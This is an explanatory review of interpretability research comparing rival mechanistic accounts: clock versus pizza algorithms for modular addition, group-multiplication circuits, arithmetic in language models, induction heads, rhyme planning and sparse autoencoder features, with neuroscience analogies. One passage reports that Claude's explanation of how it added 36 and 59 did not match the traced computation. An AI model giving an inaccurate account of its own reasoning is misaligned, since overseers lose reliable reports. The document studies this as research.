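Take 10 + 4 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 4 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87. The identities give

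cosine of the sum = 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.87) × 0.87 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87

These belong to the angle 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

The score for 3 is too close to the score for 2. With 113 numbers and a frequency of 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

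The evidence for this account was unusually thorough. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency. When the team kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the network's error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a website that rates interpretability claims, rates this one "validated", its top category, but only for toy models.

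### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and found that similar networks could use a different one. The clock has to multiply the sine or cosine of one input by that of the other, which attention can do. When the team fixed the attention in some networks so that it only added the two inputs, those networks still learned the task, using a method the team called the pizza.

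A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which is inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. Opposite ends of a line mean the same thing, and the network deals with this by taking absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The resulting score is

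pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first gets smaller as the inputs get farther apart, because their midpoint moves closer to the centre. For 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock, the right answer scores 0.87. For 10 + 4 it scores 0, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. Every other candidate also scores 0, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the right answer, although the clock algorithm easily can. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

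This weakness gives a test. Zhong and colleagues took the score of the right answer for every pair of inputs and calculated

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference ÷ spread among all pairs

The ratio is low in a pizza network, where pairs with the same difference get similar scores, and high in a clock network, where the difference is little help in predicting the score. The two example networks had ratios of 0.17 and 0.85. The team also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should in a pizza network. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

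The team could move a network from the pizza to the clock, with possible mixtures in between, by gradually increasing how much of the normal attention it kept. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left mostly unexplained. These results narrowed any claim that networks in general learn modular addition by the clock method, but didn't settle whether the original network did.

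### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use this way, so the network narrows down the answer with frequencies instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency fires for a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons at another frequency pick out a different group, and with enough frequencies only one number belongs to every group.

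McCracken and colleagues' theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and clock, pizza and MLP networks all followed this pattern. They compare the clock and pizza methods to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently. On that view, Zhong and colleagues can be right that the two differ, and McCracken and colleagues can be right about what the methods share. The shared description is easier to satisfy, though, because it doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs.

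Several of the same researchers then made the stronger claim that the clock doesn't arise naturally in these networks (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and plotted the joint activity of all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. A clock should have produced a circle, but both networks produced a filled disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. In both networks, the neurons were most active when the inputs were close together. Across 703 trained networks of each type, the two types looked nearly the same by this measure.

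The supposed clock networks and the pizza networks don't look the same by every measure. On Zhong's test of whether the inputs have symmetrical effects, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a distance of 0.775 between the two types, where 0 would mean no difference and the most dissimilar pair of designs scored 1.35. They also found a few neurons in the supposed clock networks that responded directly to the sum, as the clock method requires. These networks seem most likely to use the pizza method for much of the computation and the clock method for some of it. The circles, the frequencies and the final cosine scores in Nanda's account have all held up, but the explanation of how the network combines the two inputs may need to be replaced.

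A researcher who tries only one formula can get a good fit with the wrong one. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from the pizza formula, and the clock formula explained 81% of the variation in them. The pizza formula did equally well on artificial clock scores. In the study's own MLP networks, adding the pizza terms to the clock formula barely improved the fit, and distance irrelevance was at least 0.976, so those networks weren't using the pizza algorithm. This doesn't settle the argument about transformers, because the MLPs received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja's team had already found that networks of that design don't form the disc.

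Sager and colleagues also showed that networks can use very different numbers of neurons to run the same algorithm. They raised the number effectively in use from about 154 to 254, in a layer of 256, by changing how training distributed its corrections among the neurons. The frequencies a network uses also vary, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to its random starting weights. A correct account of the algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict which neurons or frequencies the next network will use.

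### Two readings of the same weights

A sharper disagreement arose over permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying one after another always gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to name the third and concluded that they did it by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation *a* by a matrix *M(a)*, chosen so that *M(a)M(b)* is the matrix for the combined permutation. To score a candidate *c*, the network would compute

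score = sum of the diagonal of M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹

The last matrix undoes *c*. If *c* is right, the matrices cancel out and the diagonal sum is as large as it can be. For the matrices that mattered most in the paper's main network, this sum is the number of items left in place minus one. The right answer leaves all five items in place and scores 4, while an answer with two items swapped leaves three in place and scores 2. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's method is a special case. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

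In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values. For example, one neuron assigned 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the first permutation, depending only on what that permutation did with one item, and treated the second in much the same way. The two values cancelled if and only if the combined permutation put a particular item in a particular position. Five items have 25 such item-position pairings, and knowing which ones hold identifies the permutation. The permutations that put a given item in a given position form a coset, so the team called these coset circuits.

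Both teams had good evidence, because the same weights can have both properties. We can write a permutation of five items as a table with five rows and five columns, where a single 1 in each row shows where that item goes. Multiplying the entries in the first row by 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and adding the results gives a weighted sum of matrix entries, which is what Chughtai's team looked for. This sum depends only on where the first item goes, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, which is what Stander's team looked for. A neuron that computes this sum would pass both teams' tests, and neither test would rule out the other team's account.

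In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the structure that connects the two. The matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, just as a permutation shuffles five items, and each neuron compares a pair of vectors from the set. They also explained how the neurons' outputs combine to favour the right answer. Their account was complete enough to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

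The matrix account has therefore been reinterpreted. The network does contain the matrices, but multiplying them doesn't fully describe what it does. McCracken and colleagues describe Stander's result as refuting the earlier claim that the matrix method is universal, which is fair for the method as a whole but too harsh on the evidence for the matrices. Joshi and colleagues offer a helpful analogy for such disputes. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, more measurements of the same kind would not have decided between the two teams.

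### How language models add

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and three groups have described how they do it quite differently. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues examined several open models, including Llama 3, and found that a small share of MLP neurons did most of the arithmetic. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule, such as raising the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the inputs fitted that range. Other rules concerned the last digit or the size of one input. The team found no single procedure behind these rules and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

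In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three models, one of them also a Llama, used trigonometry. The models represented a number *a* by its size together with its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa ÷ T), sin(2πa ÷ T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A number's size and any one of the circles form a helix when plotted together. The researchers proposed that the models combine the helices of the two inputs into the helix of the sum using a version of the clock algorithm. Patching in values calculated from the helix preserved much of the models' performance. But the researchers said they didn't know how the MLPs got from the inputs to the sum.

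Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the third account, also in 2025. They used a more interpretable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two main pathways, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. The second contained features that behaved like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

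Many of these findings are compatible. A neuron that reads the circle with *T* = 10 will fire at every tenth number, so Nikankin's team would record it as a rule about last digits. A neuron that reads the number's size, or the slow circle with *T* = 100, will fire over a range of numbers. If one pathway narrows the answer to 88 to 97 and the other determines that the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The helix would then describe how the models store numbers, the heuristics would describe what single neurons do with them, and the pathways would describe how those neurons work together.

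The accounts still differ on whether the models use a general rule to get from the inputs to the sum. A clock handles 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 by the same calculation, while an addition table needs a separate entry for each. Anthropic's features look more like a table, and so do the ablation results from Nikankin's team, in which removing the neurons for one heuristic did the most harm on problems where that heuristic applied. Neither result rules out a clock in the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, and different models may well have learned different methods.

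There is less evidence that language models add the way people learn at school, by carrying digits. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1, which didn't match the pathways they had traced. The false carry signal that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also casts doubt on this method, although that model could still have a real carry signal somewhere else.

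## Extending a finding to larger systems and broader abilities

A finding can be correct for the system researchers studied but not for the other systems and abilities they apply it to. Mirror neurons are probably the best-known case in neuroscience.

### Mirror neurons

In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues reported on cells in area F5, a part of the macaque brain that helps control hand movements. The cells fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it sat still and watched an experimenter do the same. In a fuller study in 1996, the group counted 92 such cells among 532 and called them mirror neurons.

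The group proposed that monkeys use these cells to understand actions. On this view, a monkey that sees a grasp activates its own programme for grasping, and so knows what the other animal is doing. Researchers soon extended the idea to people, and then to imitation, speech and empathy. In 2000 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology. Some researchers attributed autism to a faulty mirror system. In 2006 Dapretto and colleagues scanned ten children with autism and ten without while the children watched and imitated facial expressions. A frontal "mirror" area was less active in the children with autism.

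Recordings from monkeys alone couldn't support any of these extensions. Most of the human evidence came from fMRI, and a voxel that is active both when people act and when they watch may contain two separate groups of neurons. Direct evidence came in 2010, when Mukamel and colleagues recorded from 1,177 cells in 21 people with epilepsy and found some that responded both when the patients performed an action and when they saw it. But surgeons had placed the electrodes for clinical reasons, and none were in the human counterpart of F5.

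Gregory Hickok's 2009 critique was mainly about what mirror neurons do. Nobody had shown that monkeys with damage to F5 stop understanding actions. People can understand actions they are unable to perform, just as Broca's patient Leborgne understood speech but could barely speak. Hickok thought the cells might instead help an animal choose its own response to what it sees.

Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the following decade of work in 2022. They concluded that areas with mirror neurons help people distinguish observed movements, such as different types of grip, but not infer what the other person intends. They found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements. Researchers had also looked for a broken mirror system in autism and failed to find one.

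The finding that mirror neurons exist has held up, but the theory that they explain how we understand actions has been narrowed to a claim about fairly basic processing of movement. The extension to autism, which was furthest from the original recordings, has held up least well.

### How an induction head works

Interpretability has a similar case in the pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences in small transformers. Researchers call the second of the two an induction head. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give a simple example of what the pair does. After "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", a natural next word is "Susie". If each word is one token, the two heads can produce it in three steps:

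1. In an early layer, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. The position of "Susie" now also carries the information "comes after Granny".
2. In a later layer, the induction head is at the second "Granny". It looks for a position marked "comes after Granny" and finds "Susie".
3. It copies "Susie" to the current position, which makes "Susie" more likely as the next word.

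A model could also have memorised "Granny Susie" in training, so researchers identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made two claims about these heads. The first was that they exist in models of many sizes and copy by matching in this way. The second was much broader, and the team called its evidence "preliminary and indirect". It was that induction heads, by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts better as it sees more of a text:

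in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

where the loss is −log(probability of the right token). The team followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early on, and induction heads formed at the same time. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

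One-layer models never showed the jump, which fits the claim because an induction head depends on the output of an earlier head. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could match against the previous token as well as the current one, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

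The team had no ablations for its largest models and rated its evidence for them as "medium" and correlational. It also offered the rival explanation that models might learn at that moment to combine their layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with many other mechanisms.

The first claim has held up well. Gonon and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial matching task with no language in it, and every model that solved the task had formed the same pair of heads.

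### Do they explain learning from examples?

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved problems and the model has to solve a new one. Olsson and colleagues noted the difference and chose the other measure because it was more general. Later tests of the second claim have mostly used few-shot tasks.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B ten strings of letters. Strings with a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H", were labelled "Foo", and random strings were labelled "Bar". The model then labelled new strings with 91.3% accuracy. Ablating the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction, about ten heads, cut this to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it only to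 85.9%. A model with 20 billion parameters showed smaller effects in the same direction.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

These results show that some heads with high induction scores matter, but not that they matter because of induction. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, which seem to carry a summary of the task. To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model can't tell what the task is. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task:

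function-vector score = P(right answer, after replacement) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

A high score means that the head's output alone helps the model do the task, even though the examples are useless.

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90–95% of all heads, so ablating a large group of induction heads will probably remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm to few-shot accuracy as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable harm.

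Olsson's measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. So the two research groups had partly been explaining different things under the same name.

One of Crosbie and Shutova's results is harder to attribute to this overlap. They stopped the top induction heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, without ablating the whole heads, and accuracy on the letter task still fell to 65.3%. However, this also blocked those heads' attention to the earlier labels, which a function-vector head might need too. Their task, with its arbitrary labels, may also depend more on matching than the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used.

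The two kinds of head may be related. Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads instead. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, and compared them with models trained only on ordinary text with the same computing budget. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than usual, but few-shot results were no better overall.

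The results for the largest models fit that conclusion less well. Of these, the model trained on ordinary text formed induction heads in earlier layers than the others and did best on short tasks such as capitalising a word. Ablating its top induction heads cut its score on those tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for ablating random heads. For the model trained on repeated snippets, ablating the top induction heads cut the score by 14.5%. This is some evidence that induction heads help, although Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation. The snippets also replaced some of the ordinary text in the other models' training data, which could have made those models worse.

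Later work has narrowed the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The claim holds in small attention-only models if in-context learning means better prediction later in a text. In larger models, induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they don't seem to be the main mechanism of few-shot learning.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, also examined how it writes poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or chosen it in advance and written the line to end with it.

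The team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing both and activating a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, activating a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

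In *Planning or Improvisation?*, published in September 2026, Éric Jacopin tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using different sets of features and rhymes to make seven test cases. In each case the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Haiku, but that position was at the very end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, though these were much weaker. One would expect a sharp peak there if the intervention simply pushed the model towards its next word.

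In those tests the model had only the last word left to write, so it had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's original rhyme.

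He also ran a test that didn't depend on finding the right features. He took two poems that were identical except for the last word before the line break, which set a different rhyme in each, and copied all of Gemma's activity at the break from one to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4% of lines, so if Gemma has a plan at the line break, the plan seldom affects the rhyme.

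None of this refutes the claim about Haiku, as Jacopin says. Haiku can plan rhymes even if a much smaller model can't, and Jacopin estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. They were also poor at rhyming, and needed carefully prepared prompts to do it at all. If planning appears only in larger or more capable models, we should expect these results. The results count against the broader claim that language models in general plan their rhymes at the line break.

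*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's size affects whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to expect "accountant" in order to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Ablating features for words such as "accountant" made the models less likely to choose "an".

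Couplets were harder. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme fit the new ending no better than the original words did. These models seem to settle on a rhyme sound early without building the line towards a particular word, although the larger ones occasionally set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

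In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of open models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it, making that model the closest match to Haiku among these open models.

The claim about Haiku has not been overturned, but it hasn't been independently tested either, because outsiders can't run the same experiment on a private model. The general claim is narrower than it first appeared, and a model's size alone may not determine whether it plans.

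### The same circuit in another model

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows the circuits for several tasks, including the one in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary", across models of different sizes and over the course of training. As models grew or trained for longer, different heads performed parts of the computation, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, though it required more components in larger models. This supports using small models to learn about an algorithm, but a list of heads from one model won't transfer to the next.

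Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that size matters less than the design of the attention heads. He compared two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, by counting how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeating a random sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
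| Recalling facts known to every size tested | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

In Pythia, each head has its own keys, which determine how well other positions match, and its own values, which it copies. In these Qwen models, groups of six or seven heads share keys and values. Venkatesh thinks this sharing concentrates the circuits in fewer places and makes them easier to study.

The counts may exaggerate the difference, because ablating one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. In both Qwen models in the table, the most important head for each task, choosing names and recalling facts, was in the first layer. Ablating a head that early could damage almost any task, so the result doesn't show that the whole circuit for names or facts is there. Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers as a control and found no damage, but this doesn't show whether the first layer does anything specific to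 these tasks.

The counts also depend on which facts Venkatesh tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the facts that every Pythia model could recall, but only 4 on the full set that it could recall. He also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data, tokens and training methods as well as their attention. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train matched models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

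## Choosing the unit of description

Attention heads and single brain cells are convenient to study because they have clear boundaries, but those boundaries may not match the parts of a computation. Neuroscientists argued for decades over whether to describe the brain by its individual cells or by patterns across many cells. Interpretability researchers have gone through much the same argument in about ten years.

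### From single cells to populations

In 1967 Jerzy Konorski suggested that single "gnostic" cells might recognise whole objects or people. Such cells are better known as grandmother cells, a name that began as a joke in a lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which each high-level sensory neuron stands for something specific in the world and what we perceive depends on which few of these neurons are active. Charles Gross's recordings from monkeys seemed to fit these ideas, since he found some cells that responded to hands and others that responded to faces.

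The most striking later evidence came from people with epilepsy. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell that responded to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another that responded to Halle Berry's face and to her written name. But they showed each patient only about a hundred pictures and recorded from a tiny sample of cells. If only one cell in the brain responded to Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it. So many cells must respond to each person, and each cell probably responds to several people or things. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series.

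Meanwhile, other researchers were finding information that no single cell carried. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues studied cells in the motor cortex of monkeys. Each cell fired most for one direction of arm movement, but also fired for many others. The team could predict the movement by combining the cells:

movement direction ≈ sum over cells of (firing above average × preferred direction)

If a cell that prefers "up" and a cell that prefers "right" fire equally, the arm moves diagonally, although neither cell prefers that direction.

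Cells can also respond to combinations of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Suppose a monkey has to remember a picture for one of two tasks, and we record from two cells:

| Picture and task | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, recognition | Fires | Fires |
| Dog, recognition | Silent | Fires |
| Cat, recall | Silent | Silent |
| Dog, recall | Fires | Silent |

If two cells each fire for cats as often as for dogs, a researcher looking for "cat cells" would discard both. The pair could still identify a cat if the picture is a cat whenever both cells fire or both stay silent. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues found a realistic version of this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. According to Hu and colleagues, the team could still read task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

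Sometimes even one population is too small a unit. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice waiting to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each side can apparently restore the other's activity, which recordings from one side alone would not have revealed.

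The single-cell findings have mostly survived. Face cells exist and matter for seeing faces, but researchers have changed their minds about what each one contributes. In 2017, Chang and Tsao found that each of a monkey's face cells seems to measure a face's position along one axis on which faces vary. They could reconstruct the face a monkey was seeing from about 200 cells. A single cell responded equally to very different faces if they had the same value on its axis. Barlow was right that single cells can be informative and that few may be active at once, but the idea that one cell stands for one object has been overturned.

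### More features than neurons

Researchers studying image classifiers also began with single neurons. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described neurons that detected cars or curves, and another that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in a layer's activity, and these directions overlap.

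Suppose two neurons have to store three features. The three directions can be 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Reading one feature's direction while only another feature is active gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5. So if only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three readings are

1, −0.5, −0.5

The network can set negative values to zero, which leaves the correct answer. If the first two features are active together, the readings are

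0.5, 0.5, −1

Now both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to store features this way if the features are rare enough.

Superposition resembles mixed selectivity because in both, one neuron helps represent several things. But superposition is a more hopeful idea for anyone trying to understand a network because, unlike mixed selectivity, it implies that a clean set of features exists and is only hard to see.

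### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions. An SAE computes its list of feature activities *z* from the network's activity *h*, then rebuilds *h* from *z*:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and the columns of *W₂* are the feature directions. Training adjusts the matrices *W₁* and *W₂* and the constants *b₁* and *b₂* to minimise

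‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z) + αL

The first two terms are the usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a penalty for using features, *S(z)*. In the original design, *S(z)* is the sum of the entries of *z*. Some designs add *L*, with a small weight α, so that features that have stopped activating can become useful again. Others, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

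In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. A person rated how well explanations fitted a sample of neurons and features, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. The team called the features "relatively monosemantic", meaning that each mostly responds to one concept. They also reported that features split into finer ones in larger SAEs, and left open whether there was a true number of features.

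In 2024 Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, with as many as 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the team forced it to be very active, the model described itself as the bridge. The team also reported that many features were missing. For example, Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

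Lin and Liu criticise both papers for relying on unstated assumptions, for example that the features are the network's own units and can't be divided further. They are right that the papers don't formally list their assumptions, but neither paper claimed to have found a final set of features. Many people did hope that a large enough SAE would find one.

### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested that hope by comparing SAEs of different sizes. The researchers counted two features as similar if the cosine of the angle between their directions was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 (43%) had no similar feature in an SAE half its size. People often quote this share as about a third. An earlier post on the same experiment, Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gave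 35% in the text, but its table also adds up to 657. In the post, Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 cutoff somewhat arbitrary, so the exact share matters less than what the features do. When the researchers added the 657 features to the smaller SAE one at a time, 628 improved its reconstruction.

Missing features are not very damaging by themselves, because a small dictionary has to leave something out. A more serious problem was that many features in larger SAEs seemed to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

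The penalty on feature strengths encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for a blue square. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.4. An SAE with a large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn nine features for three colours and three shapes, although six would be enough. Enlarging the dictionary won't reliably fix this and may make it worse.

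### Features with holes

Training an SAE for sparsity can also leave gaps in a feature that looks reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short".

A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it made the model much less likely to give the right letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it had little effect. The word's feature had absorbed the letter's, which lets the SAE use one feature where it would otherwise need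 two.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others. They also reproduced it in a toy setting when one feature was active only if another was. Their test covers only first letters, so we don't know from it how common absorption is for more abstract concepts. But the results show that reading a feature's strongest examples isn't enough to find its exceptions, which would be a serious problem for anyone using a feature to detect deception.

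### New seeds

If an SAE finds the network's own units, training it again from different random weights should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% did, and even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had appeared in no other. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a plausible description of a feature doesn't show that it will appear in another run.

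Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of features matched between SAEs of the same size. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's result than it seems to, because Leask's SAEs were smaller and used the original penalty on features, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used the TopK design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on GPT-2. With about the same number of features active at a time, 0.3% of features were unstable in the original design, compared with 10% in TopK. But the original design explained less of the variance in the network's activity (83%, compared with 89%).

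Stability doesn't prove that features are real units, either. Leask's SAEs produced nearly the same features each time, but many of them were still combinations.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to find out which features reappear across training runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

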